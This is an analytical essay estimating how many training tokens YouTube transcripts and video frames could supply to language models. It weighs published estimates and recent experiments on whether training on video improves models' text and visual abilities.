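Only 28% of videos are in English, but they run somewhat longer than average, so English may make up around a third of the hours. The estimate would then include perhaps 0.3 to 1.2 trillion tokens of filtered English. The conversion of 0.8 words per token is wrong for speech in other languages, because many tokenizers split Hindi or Arabic into smaller pieces than English, which raises the token count without adding information.

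### Comparing the result with other figures

Educating Silicon's own estimate is that YouTube holds 7 trillion tokens before filtering. It multiplied 14.7 billion videos by a mean length of 615 seconds, then assumed that a quarter of videos contain useful speech, at 140 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. The inputs come from the same Amherst research, so this isn't really independent confirmation. Multiplying the number of videos by their mean length gives 150.7 billion minutes, so those two inputs are probably also the source of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure.

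Existing transcript collections are tiny by comparison. YODAS, a speech dataset that academic researchers assembled from YouTube, has about 500,000 hours in more than 100 languages, which would yield less than 6 billion tokens at 11,250 tokens an hour. YouTube-Commons, a collection of transcripts from about 3 million freely licensed videos, has nearly 45 billion words, but most of them are in machine translations of the original transcripts. Its roughly 22.7 million transcripts average about 2,000 words each, so one original per video would come to about 6 billion words, or roughly 8 billion tokens.

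Neither collection can confirm the total for YouTube, and scaling up from a convenient sample such as YouTube-Commons would be misleading. If every one of the 15 billion videos public in mid-2024 had a 2,000-word transcript, YouTube would hold about 37 trillion tokens of speech, more than nonstop talking could produce in all its hours of video. Uploaders who choose a free licence and whose videos have captions evidently talk more than the typical uploader.

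More than half of videos have no caption data, according to Zuckerman and McGrady. To get text from those videos, a developer would have to download the audio and transcribe it, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.

If developers trained on 1 to 4 trillion tokens of transcripts about three times each, as Epoch's text estimate roughly assumes, the transcripts would add the equivalent of 3 to 12 trillion tokens to Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion, or 1 to 4%. If corpora grew 2.4-fold a year, this increase would postpone the data ceiling by a little over two weeks at most.

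New uploads don't change this estimate much. At 500 hours a minute, people add about 260 million hours of video a year, which would be 3 trillion tokens if all of it were speech. If a third of it is speech and the same filtering applies, that leaves 0.1 to 0.4 trillion tokens a year. YouTube says people upload more than 20 million videos a day, but most of these are now Shorts, so the number of videos is growing much faster than the amount of speech.

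### Other recordings of speech

YouTube isn't the only place where people talk in public. Educating Silicon made rough estimates for several others, all before any filtering or deduplication.

| Source | Estimated transcript tokens | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 7 trillion | 14.7 billion videos, a quarter with useful speech |
| TikTok | 4.9 trillion | 250 billion videos of 35 to 40 seconds, 18% with speech |
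| Podcasts | 0.75 trillion | 100 million episodes of 40 minutes |
| Radio archives | 0.6 trillion | A guess at what survives and is accessible |
| Television archives | 0.07 trillion | A guess with high uncertainty |

The total is about 13 trillion tokens, less than Llama 3's training corpus. Podcasts are probably the best material per hour, because people make them to be listened to and often use decent microphones, but there are surprisingly few hours of them. The TikTok figure is the weakest of the large ones because it uses YouTube's share of speech. Hypebot's *85% of TikTok and 84% of YouTube videos include music* (2024) reports that the content-tracking company Pex found music in those shares of videos. Background music makes speech harder to transcribe, but not useless.

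Private speech contains far more tokens than YouTube. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that people speak 1.9 trillion words a day on the phone, or about 2.5 trillion tokens, so three days of calls would exceed its figure for all of YouTube. As far as the blog's author knows, nobody except state intelligence agencies keeps call content at scale, so calls count for zero tokens in the table of available text. The blog also estimates that people speak about 115 trillion words a day in total, or roughly 150 trillion tokens. Speech is scarce as training data only because so little of it is recorded in a form that developers could lawfully collect.

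### Whether transcripts are worth more than their volume

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote that companies do train on transcribed YouTube audio, and that its value lies in showing models what spoken conversation looks like, not in its volume. This is plausible. Novels and interviews contain plenty of dialogue, but most of it has been tidied up. In real conversation, people interrupt each other, correct themselves and check whether the listener has understood. A model that talks with people could benefit from seeing this.

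Small sources can matter a lot. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that all publicly accessible code comes to about 0.78 trillion tokens, less than the low end of the transcript estimate, but developers would not want to train a general-purpose model without code. It puts academic articles at about a trillion. If transcripts taught models something that written text rarely contains, 1 to 4 trillion tokens would be more than enough.

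Random samples contain speech that few people would write down. Zuckerman and McGrady's list includes condominium board meetings, homework assignments, classified advertisements for cars and messages to friends. Practical instruction is probably another example, because someone repairing a tap will often describe steps that a written guide would skip. Speech may also help most in languages with few written web pages. About 20 languages each account for at least 1% of YouTube's videos. Hindi is one of the largest, but its videos average only 196 seconds, so the number of videos overstates the amount of Hindi speech.

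The argument against transcripts is that they are weak in the subjects developers most want to improve. Much of the recent progress in language models is in programming and mathematics, and people seldom read out code or equations in full. Transcripts also contain fairly little teaching. In the four-language study, about 55% of English videos had a category other than the default, and 8% of those were in education, which is less than 5% of all English videos. The same calculation gives about 7% for Hindi. If 5 to 7% of YouTube's speech were educational, that would be around half a trillion tokens before filtering, including school homework as well as university lectures. This estimate is rough because uploaders choose the categories, and they misclassified more than half of the gaming videos.

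Recognition errors make the problem worse. The four-language study attributes them to cheap microphones, background noise, several people speaking at once, and speakers who switch languages. It also cites earlier research in which transcription software did worse for women, non-native speakers and people from Scotland. Zuckerman and McGrady find Whisper effective on YouTube and say their transcription is improving, but they still can't transcribe every video accurately. A recognizer probably gets technical terms wrong more often than ordinary words, because it relies partly on which words usually occur together and tends to pick a common word over a rare one when the sound is unclear. A wrong drug name or a missing "not" can make a correct explanation false, and a filter that looks for fluent text won't catch the error.

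None of these arguments is backed by a controlled training experiment. Without one, it's reasonable to expect transcripts to help with conversation and some practical knowledge, but to help little with mathematics or code.

Better speech recognition would fix only part of the technical weakness. When a lecturer points at the board and says "so this term goes to zero," even a perfect transcript leaves out the equation.

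## How many tokens the pictures in video would yield

A video's frames can give a model information that the transcript leaves out, such as an equation on a board or things that nobody mentions. Pictures yield far more tokens than speech, but the developer largely decides how many more, because video has no natural unit like the word.

### From frames to tokens

To feed a frame to a language model, a developer usually shrinks it to a fixed size and cuts it into a grid of small squares. A separate network, the encoder, turns each square into a list of numbers that describes what the square shows. A second, smaller network converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. Each list then takes up one place in the model's input, just as a text token does, and counts as one visual token. For any collection of video:

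visual tokens = tokens per frame × frames per second × seconds of video

Only the last of these is a fact about the video. The developer picks the other two.

Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, provide a real example. Their team at Meta trained a small language model on 6.99 million YouTube clips of 16 frames each, which came to 64.4 billion visual tokens:

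64.4 billion tokens ÷ (6.99 million clips × 16 frames) ≈ 576 tokens per frame

That is a grid of 24 by 24. The team's encoder, SigLIP, cuts a frame of 384 by 384 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which should give 27 rows of 27, or 729 squares. Presumably the team shrank the grid before passing it to the language model. With all 729 squares, the same clips would have come to 81.5 billion tokens.

The team took one frame every five seconds. At that rate an hour of video has 720 frames and about 415,000 visual tokens, some 37 times as many as an hour of nonstop talking. For the 2.45 billion hours that Omdia estimated for YouTube:

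2.45 billion hours × 415,000 tokens an hour ≈ 1,000 trillion tokens

This is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of all the raw text on the public web, and 22 times the largest disclosed training corpus.

One frame every five seconds is enough for a lecture in which each slide stays up for a minute, but a tennis serve can start and finish between two frames. Taking one frame a second multiplies the total by five. The choice of encoder matters even more. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* cites Chameleon-34B, a model that uses 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and a compact encoder that uses only 32 for an image of 256 by 256. The table shows the totals at these rates for the same 2.45 billion hours.

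| Tokens per frame | One frame every 5 seconds | One frame a second | 24 frames a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 (compact encoder) | 56 trillion | 280 trillion | 6,800 trillion |
| 576 (Meta's video study) | 1,000 trillion | 5,100 trillion | 122,000 trillion |
| 1,024 (Chameleon-34B) | 1,800 trillion | 9,000 trillion | 217,000 trillion |

The largest total is 3,840 times the smallest, and the footage is identical.

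A higher token count also requires more computing, since a model needs about as much to process a visual token as a text token. At the Chinchilla ratio, a single pass over 1,000 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI thought that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. So even at Meta's low frame rate, training on the pictures on YouTube would take more computing than the largest run Epoch expected this decade, even without any text.

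### Epoch's conversion into text

Villalobos and colleagues tried to avoid the arbitrary choice of encoder by estimating how much text would carry the same information as a picture. They put the world's stock of video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion text tokens and its stock of images at 300 trillion. Unlike their estimates for text, these figures have no confidence intervals.

They assumed that people had taken on the order of a couple of trillion pictures a year for ten years. Earlier research had suggested that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens, while encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image. They took the geometric mean of the two figures, which for 3 and 300 is 30. Ten trillion pictures at 30 tokens each make 300 trillion tokens, so the published total matches one trillion pictures a year better than two.

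This figure is very rough. The lower value of three tokens comes from images of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. The total also includes all the pictures people take, many of which stay on a phone or in a private account, so the stock a developer could lawfully collect must be a good deal smaller.

The rule for video goes as follows:

- People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and over ten years that makes about 9.5 trillion seconds.
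- Each second is worth as much as one independent image, or 30 tokens.
- YouTube has 7% of internet traffic, so dividing by 0.07 gives the total for all platforms.

Following these steps does not give the published result:

9.5 trillion seconds × 30 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,050 trillion

The published 1,350 trillion is a third of that, and it matches a rate of 10 tokens per second of video almost exactly. The paper's intermediate figure for YouTube alone, 100 trillion, also implies a rate of 10. The authors may have changed the rate without updating both the description and the total. Hwang and colleagues still cited the published total in October 2026, when they called video the largest non-text source of data and put it at about 2.6 times the size of the indexed web.

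Ten years of YouTube uploads at that rate come to 2.6 billion hours, within the range of 2.3 to 2.7 billion that other evidence supports. The weak step is the division by 0.07, which multiplies YouTube's total by 14. Internet traffic includes Google searches and much else that involves no video, so a 7% share of traffic doesn't imply a 7% share of footage. Educating Silicon's estimate for TikTok is about 2.6 billion hours, roughly the same as YouTube. To justify the multiplier, Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese platforms would together have to hold 12 times as much video as YouTube.

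One reason the estimate could be too low is that video is much easier to produce than text. Villalobos and colleagues note that manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If every one of them recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as now exists, though much of it would show nothing useful, such as the inside of a pocket.

If the estimates are right, video and images would together add 1,650 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text. If training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year and the new tokens were as good as text, that would delay reaching the data ceiling by about 20 months. Villalobos and colleagues themselves concluded that the stock of images and video was too small to prevent a bottleneck.

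### Epoch's second estimate

In its report on scaling through 2030, Epoch AI redid the calculation with about 10 trillion seconds of video and 10 trillion images, counting each second and each image as 22 tokens.

| | Villalobos and colleagues | Epoch AI's report on 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per image | 30 | 22 |
| Tokens per second of video | 30 stated, 10 implied by the total | 22 |
| Allowance for platforms other than YouTube | 14-fold | None |
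| Images | 300 trillion | 220 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | 220 trillion |

The estimate for video fell by a factor of six, mostly because Epoch stopped scaling by traffic. The paper multiplied YouTube's footage by 14 because YouTube had 7% of traffic, while the later report took the same 7% as a reason to think that the internet as a whole has not much more video than YouTube. The later interpretation is closer to the TikTok comparison, though another source as large as YouTube would still double the total.

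The rate of 22 tokens comes from the compact encoder. It describes an image with 32 tokens, but it picks each of them from a dictionary of 2^11 entries, while a text token typically comes from a dictionary of about 2^16. A choice among 2^11 options carries at most 11 bits of information and a choice among 2^16 carries at most 16, so:

32 image tokens × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

This adjustment is sensible, but it works only for encoders that have a dictionary. The visual tokens in Meta's study are lists of 2,048 continuous numbers, so they have no dictionary size to adjust for.

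Epoch estimated that an image or a second of video would yield 2 to 290 tokens, and called this "an extremely rough guess". The high end comes from an encoder that uses 256 tokens and a larger dictionary, and the low end is about the rate of ordinary speech. At these rates, 20 trillion images and seconds of video would yield between 40 trillion and 5,800 trillion tokens.

The report's summary describes multimodal data as "plausibly tripling" the supply, but by its central figures, adding 440 trillion visual tokens to about 500 trillion text tokens would not quite double it. At 2.4-fold annual growth, that would postpone the ceiling by less than nine months.

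Epoch's final range for 2030, after allowing for quality, repetition and growth, is 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens, including text. To illustrate the top of the range, Epoch assumed 2,000 trillion text tokens and a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000 trillion. It doubled this for growth by 2030, discarded 80% as poor quality and assumed models would read the rest ten times. Ten readings is a lot, because in experiments by Chai and Xiong, repeated text had on average fallen to half the value of fresh text by the tenth reading or well before. Nobody has shown that video keeps its value better when repeated.

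### Neighbouring frames are nearly alike

The highest counts in the encoder table come from treating every frame as new, even though most frames closely resemble the one before. Compression software keeps video files small by storing a complete picture only occasionally and recording the changes in between. An encoder that handles each frame separately, like the one in Meta's study, encodes the repeated content every time. If a speaker stands in front of the same wall for an hour, the model receives tokens for that wall 720 times.

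File sizes give a rough idea of how much of a video is repetition. Epoch AI puts a typical high-resolution photograph at 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video at about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second. By this measure, a second of video contains about a seventh as much information as a photograph. If a photograph counts as 22 tokens, a second of video counts as about three, and the pictures in all of YouTube's videos come to about 27 trillion tokens, close to the 28 trillion that nonstop talking for the same number of hours would produce.

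This figure is probably too low, because photographs usually have more pixels than video frames and video compression discards more detail. But it shows how much of a total like 1,000 trillion tokens could come from repeated images of the same scene.

Audio also contains a lot of redundant information. According to Epoch AI, good audio compression needs just under 100 text-token equivalents a second, while a transcript of someone talking needs about three. The rest describes the voice, the room and the background noise. Some of this is worth learning, such as whether the speaker is joking, but a model doesn't need the room described again every second.

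Some people in the field see redundancy as an advantage. Le (2025), a data scientist summarizing arguments by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in *Model Distillation*, writes that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of training, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, so it can learn nothing from data whose parts are unrelated. A ball's position in one frame helps predict its position in the next only because the frames overlap, and from many such pairs a model could learn how balls move. This is a good reason to expect models to learn from video, but the token count still overstates how much they can learn. A model would learn much less from the millionth video of a bouncing ball than from the first, even though both are equally redundant internally. In Meta's study, the gains on image and video tests levelled off after 30% of the training.

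### LeCun's comparison with a child

LeCun makes the best-known case for the size of visual data. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found AMI, a company that builds models of the physical world. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared a language model with a four-year-old:

- The model reads 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it.
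- The child has been awake for 16,000 hours. About 2 million optic nerve fibres carry 10 bytes a second each, which makes about 1,100 trillion bytes.

So the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. YouTube's users upload about 16,000 hours of video every half hour, so developers have plenty of footage on this scale. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting in the world, and that text contains too little information for a machine to learn the same things.

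The ratio has since shrunk. LeCun (2025) raised the text figure to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. At the old rate for the optic nerve, the child would still have received 12 times as much data. But IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun as calling the two amounts comparable, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) puts both at about 100 trillion bytes. For the child's total to be that low, each fibre would have to carry about one byte a second instead of ten. The argument probably never depended on the exact number, since it can accommodate a tenfold change in its main input.

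At the rate in Meta's study, which counts the squares in one frame every five seconds, the child's 16,000 hours of sight come to 6.6 billion visual tokens, about 1/1,500 of the 10 trillion text tokens in LeCun's first comparison. Measured in bytes through the optic nerve, the same hours hold 50 times as much data as the text the model has read, though neither unit measures what the child learned.

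In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman raised an objection, suggesting that language is already very compressed, so a byte of text holds much more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that intelligence needs some grounding in reality, physical or simulated, and that people rely on mental models that have little to do with language when they build something or pick it up. That is a reasonable case for using video to train a robot to load a dishwasher, but a weaker one for using video as a substitute for text. A developer who runs out of text wants better writing, programming and mathematics, and a four-year-old can't do any of these well after 16,000 hours of looking. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so other senses can supply much of whatever vision contributes to language.

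LeCun's own research gives another reason to distrust the raw count. The common approach is to cut frames into squares and train a large model to predict the next ones. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). When a camera pans across a room, nobody could predict the carpet's pattern from the earlier frames. LeCun wants models to learn a summary of each scene that leaves out such details, and to make their predictions within that summary. If he is right, a good model should ignore most of the bytes in his comparison.

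### An exchange rate

Adding video to a stock of text requires knowing how many text tokens a visual token replaces. The closest measurement so far is for still images. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained small models, mostly of 300 million parameters, on varying mixtures of text and images. They then fitted a scaling law that counts each token of image data as a fraction of a text token. For loss on text, a token from web pages with pictures counted as 0.77 of a text token, and a token from images with short captions as 0.44. Part of the 0.77 must come from the ordinary prose on those web pages.

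These rates leave out a penalty that the law also includes, because image data pulls the model away from plain text. For a model trained on 30 billion text tokens, the formula implies that adding 30 billion tokens of illustrated web pages would improve the text loss only as much as about 6 billion more text tokens, a rate of about 0.2. With more data of both kinds, the benefit shrinks while the penalty stays, and beyond roughly 60 billion tokens of each, the formula predicts that adding the pictures would make the text loss worse. That is past the range of most of the experiments, so this is a possible risk rather than a firm prediction.

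The rate also depends on what one wants the model to learn. When Liew and colleagues measured loss on captions instead of text, a text token was worth only 0.013 of a caption token. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which covers models trained from scratch on text, images and video, reports that vision is "significantly more data-hungry than language". A model may therefore use up much of the visual stock in learning to see well.

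How much a visual token is worth relative to a text token is much more uncertain than how many hours of video exist. If a visual token were worth 0.77 of a text token, YouTube's 1,000 trillion visual tokens would be worth 770 trillion text tokens, more than all the raw text on the public web. If it were worth 0.01, they would be worth 10 trillion, less than Llama 3's corpus. To measure this value, someone has to train one model with video and another without it, and compare how well they handle text.

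## Experiments that train models on video

Several teams have trained models with and without visual data to answer different questions. Some tested whether video improves a model's understanding of video and pictures, and some tested whether it improves the model's performance on text. Others tested only whether a model can learn to understand visual data without getting worse at text.

Video could replace text as training data only if training on it improved a model's text ability. Most of the published gains are in vision, which are useful but don't delay the date when a developer runs out of text.

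### Text and video from scratch

*Beyond Language Modeling* appears to report the largest public controlled comparison. A team at Meta and New York University, with LeCun among the senior authors, published it in March 2026. The team trained every model from scratch because an already trained language model contains so much knowledge that it is hard to tell what the new data added.

The main models used 1.5 billion parameters for each token. They learned text in the usual way. For pictures, the team added random noise to each encoded frame and trained the models to recover the clean frame from the noisy one and whatever came before it. This method, called diffusion, needs no captions, so the models could learn from raw video.

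The team compared three mixtures, each with 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion tokens of other data:

- text and raw video
- text and captioned images from the web
- text, raw video, captioned images, and video paired with descriptions of actions, such as a robot's movements

The control model was trained only on 520 billion text tokens. The encoder produced 256 tokens per frame and the team sampled one frame per second, so 520 billion video tokens correspond to about 560,000 hours of footage.

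The team then measured perplexity on two collections of held-out text. One came from the same source of web pages as the training text, and the other, an in-house collection called Notes, was less similar to the training data. On the web pages, the model trained with raw video did slightly better than the text-only model. On Notes, all three mixtures did worse than text alone. Of the three, raw video gave the best results on both collections and captioned images gave the worst.

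The team blames the captions for most of the harm. Captions are short and oddly phrased, so training on billions of them shifts a model away from ordinary prose. To test this, the team measured how much three sets of captions differed from the web text, and found that text perplexity worsened more with the sets that differed more, especially on Notes. Three sets are not many, but the explanation also fits the good result for raw video, which has no captions. The same effect may account for part of the penalty that Liew and colleagues found when they mixed image data into text.

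The text-only model in this comparison was trained on as much text as the others but on half as many tokens in total. That suits a developer who has used up the available text and still has computing to spare. But the developer could also train on the same text again. By the Chinchilla formula, another 520 billion tokens of text would lower the loss by about 0.024, which is a 2.4% lower perplexity, and Chai and Xiong found that text helps nearly as much the second time as the first. Video would have to help more than that to be the best use of the computing, at least for text ability. *Beyond Language Modeling* describes video's effect on text as minimal.

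Smaller runs gave the same result. The team trained models on every combination of text and captioned images, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. Adding images to a fixed amount of text helped slightly on web pages and hurt slightly on Notes. Adding text to a fixed amount of images consistently improved image generation, a much larger benefit than images brought to text.

The benefits of video for visual tasks are much clearer. In one test, models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures plus 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or unlabelled video all scored higher than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. In another, a model had to predict what a robot would see after it moved. Adding 50 billion tokens of raw video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data worked better than doubling the navigation data or adding text or captioned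 images. Later runs did nearly as well when navigation data made up only 1% of the total.

### How much visual data a model needs

The same team fitted scaling laws for the two kinds of data. It trained models of different sizes at several compute budgets and found the best number of parameters N and of tokens D for each budget C. Both grow as powers of the budget:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, where a + b = 1

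As the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a and the best amount of training data in proportion to C^b. If b is larger than a, extra compute should go more into data than into a bigger model. For text, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53, close to the even split behind the Chinchilla ratio. For vision, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63, so a larger share of extra compute should go into data than for text.

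This small difference in the exponents compounds as models grow. Combining the two laws gives D ∝ N^(b/a), so the optimal amount of data grows as N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for vision. The optimal ratio of visual tokens to text tokens therefore grows as N^0.57. It is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion than at 1 billion.

Liew and colleagues measured how much text a visual token replaces, whereas these exponents describe how many visual tokens must accompany each text token for a model to learn both as well as its size allows. That number rises as models grow. Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters needs equal amounts of each. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 trillion text tokens, and the exponents imply 51 times as many visual tokens, or about 1,000 trillion. That is roughly the number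 of visual tokens in all of YouTube at one frame every five seconds. Training a very large model to process images well could alone use up the whole apparent surplus of visual data.

Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap. They split much of each layer into many small blocks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computing per token. The table compares these models with dense models, which don't use such routing. The last column applies the calculation above to both sets of exponents.

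| Type of model | b for text | b for vision | Rise in visual tokens needed per text token, from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 51-fold |
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | about 10-fold |

The experts also specialized by type of data, without being assigned one. Most handled mainly text, but the later layers had more experts that handled images or both text and images. The team takes this as a sign that language needs many parameters while vision needs a lot of data.

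This is of limited help to a developer who is short of text, though, because the gap shrank almost entirely through a rise in the exponent for text. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text and not much less visual data.

The exponents may also be different for video, because the team measured vision loss on captioned photographs, whereas neighbouring video frames repeat much of the same content. The reported comparisons go up to 10^21 operations, enough to train a model of about 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, so the figures for 1 trillion parameters are a very long extrapolation.

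At that largest budget, the dense model trained on both kinds of data had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. Among mixture-of-experts models, the text-only one did better, with 12.0 against 12.3. The two differences are about the same size but in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence for any general effect of visual data on how well models predict text.

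### Replacing the pictures with blanks

Scaling laws for mixed data go back at least to 2023, when Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues extended scaling laws to cases in which two kinds of data help each other or compete. They are hard to apply to pictures because most visual training data also contains writing. If a model gets better at text after training on illustrated web pages, it may have learned from the words rather than the pictures.

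A group at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong addressed this in two studies of still images. The earlier one, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trained mixture-of-experts models at six sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters per token. The training data was 250 billion tokens of text plus up to 30% as many tokens of images with captions or surrounding text. Adding the image data hardly changed the models' average scores on 16 text benchmarks.

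They also found that, to reach the same text loss as a text-only model, the model with the largest share of image data needed 16.9% more compute in total but about 10% less compute on text, so the image data had replaced some of the text. From their figures, each unit of compute used on image data replaced roughly 0.4 to 0.5 units used on text.

Their scaling exponents also differ from Meta's. At the largest share of image data, b was about 0.35 for text and 0.38 for image data, and the same calculation as before gives a rise of only 1.6-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The most likely reason is that these models only had to predict words, including the words that accompany pictures, while Meta's had to predict the pictures themselves. If so, Meta's models needed so much data because they had to learn to predict pictures. But the two groups also used different architectures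 and data.

In the later study, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the images by training pairs of models on identical text in identical order. One model in each pair received the real images, and the other received blank tokens in the same positions, so both did the same amount of computing.

The two performed almost identically on plain text. The difference in loss stayed between −0.1% and +0.13% and averaged almost exactly zero, and the average scores on 15 general language benchmarks were also close. So the pictures themselves did not measurably improve the prediction of ordinary text. Any value the image data had as a substitute for text in the earlier study probably came from the accompanying words.

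That result weakens the case for raw video as a substitute for text, since raw video has no accompanying words. But a model's average loss can hide a gain in one skill, and the study found such a gain in spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues gave the models text-only questions about space, such as where an object is after a series of moves. At the largest size, the model trained on real images got 44.3% right and its counterpart got 39.9%. In Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model must write out the moves that stack blocks correctly, the scores were 27.6% and 21.0%.

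This is the best evidence so far that pictures can teach a model something it then uses in text. The benefit appeared at five of the six model sizes, but it was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters and only about 1.2 points at 590 million and 874 million. The comparison doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the team retrained the same models. Puzzles about blocks and mazes are also quite different from programming and mathematics. Video might help more than stills with such puzzles because it shows motion, but this study doesn't test that.

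### Adding video to a finished language model

Developers who already have a good language model would rather train it further on video than train a new one from scratch. Hwang and colleagues at Meta tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They call their method mid-training because it comes between the original training on text and the instruction tuning that teaches a model to answer questions.

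As the language model reads a clip's visual tokens in order, a small added network predicts the next token from the model's internal state. Training adjusts the whole system so that the predicted and true tokens, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. This training uses no text, not even captions. V-JEPA 2, an earlier video model, similarly learned to predict encoded regions of video instead of pixels, and it learned enough to support planning physical actions.

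After training the model for one pass through the clips, Hwang and colleagues tuned it on 3.9 million images with questions and answers. They tuned a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B the same way, but without first training it on the video. They also trained two versions that had to produce a caption instead of the next visual token. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had written these captions to describe the action in each pair of consecutive frames. The table gives average scores in percent.

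| Training before instruction tuning | 4 video benchmarks | 10 image benchmarks | 14 text benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 |
| Caption of the current frame | 51.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| Caption of the next frame | 52.5 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Next visual token | 52.6 | 53.8 | 48.9 |

Training on raw video improved the score on all 14 of those benchmarks, raising the video average by 2.9 points and the image average by 5.1. The largest gain on a video benchmark was 4.8 points, on EgoSchema, which consists of questions about long first-person recordings.

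It is less clear that the model learned these things from motion. The largest gains on images were 8.2 points for reading charts and 6.4 for reading scanned documents, and neither task involves movement. The gains may simply have come from more practice with visual tokens before the tuning began. Hwang and colleagues say that a test with shuffled frames would be needed to find out. A version trained on the same number of unrelated photographs would also help.

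Models can also answer some video benchmark questions without seeing the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested 17 leading models on three video benchmarks, showing them only the questions and answer options. Every model family scored more than 20 points above chance. One of the benchmarks was Video-MME, on which mid-training raised the score by 2.3 points. Part of that gain could come from better reasoning about the questions.

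On text, the model trained on video averaged 48.9 and the one without it averaged 48.0. Both scored below the original Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 51.4, because instruction tuning on images had damaged the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original scored 73.4%, the tuned model without video 49.9%, and the one with video 54.8%. Training on video seems to have limited the damage, perhaps because the model had already adapted to visual tokens and the tuning had to change it less. That is useful to developers building models that take visual input.

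Even the advantage of 0.9 points may be noise. Two benchmarks, GSM8K and a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH, account for 86% of it, and the model with video led by an average of 0.14 points on the other twelve. It led by 5.5 points on BBH, but instruction-tuning runs from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points on that benchmark. A difference that large on one benchmark changes the 14-benchmark average by 0.8 points, which is almost the whole advantage.

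Most of the gains in visual understanding came in the first 30% of the mid-training, when the image average rose by 4.9 points and the video average by 3.1. Both changed by less than half a point after that. By then the model had processed 19.5 billion visual tokens, or about 47,000 hours of footage sampled at one frame every five seconds. That is about 0.002% of the footage on YouTube. The gains might continue for longer with a larger model, denser sampling or longer clips, but for this model and method, most of the available video would have added very little.

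The caption baselines favor using raw video. Training on captions of the next frame gave almost the same video and image scores as training on the frames themselves, so writing captions brought no benefit. The caption models also did worse on text, although they trained on text and the video model didn't. To match the training budgets, Hwang and colleagues compared the caption models with a video model halfway through its training, which cut the video model's text lead over next-frame captions from 1.5 points to 0.9. The caption models' lower text scores agree with the finding in *Beyond Language Modeling* that captions shift a model away from ordinary prose, though both leads are small enough to be noise.

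### Captioning video at scale

Academic researchers have had little video to train on. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger open collection. They searched Common Crawl for links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion and extracted 1.3 billion. They tried to download 130 million of these videos and succeeded with 80 million, which run for 13.5 million hours. The largest earlier public collection they list has 760,000 hours. The new collection is equal to only about 0.6% of the footage on YouTube.

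The team has captioned far fewer videos than it has downloaded. It cut 2.4 million of the videos into 55 million short clips, totaling 168,000 hours. It used a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to describe each clip in at most 20 words, based on up to 32 frames. Another model described the sound of 10 million clips in at most ten words each, and a third captioned 300 million separate frames.

Short captions yield little text. The team estimates that all 80 million videos would make 1.8 billion clips. At 20 words each, the captions would come to about 45 billion tokens. At the same rate, all of YouTube would yield about 8 trillion, which is similar to the estimates for its speech before filtering. Longer captions would yield more tokens, but a model would have written them all, so they count as synthetic data and have the same problems.

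To test the collection, Hochlehnert and colleagues trained models to match clips with captions. The models learn to give similar codes to a clip and its caption, and different codes to unrelated clips and captions. The table shows how the largest model's average benchmark score changed with the amount of data. The benchmarks involve recognising actions and finding the clip that matches a description.

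| Size of the collection of clips | Clips processed in training | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 10 million | 61.3 |
| 10 million | 50 million | 61.4 |
| 50 million | 10 million | 61.5 |
| 50 million | 50 million | 62.0 |

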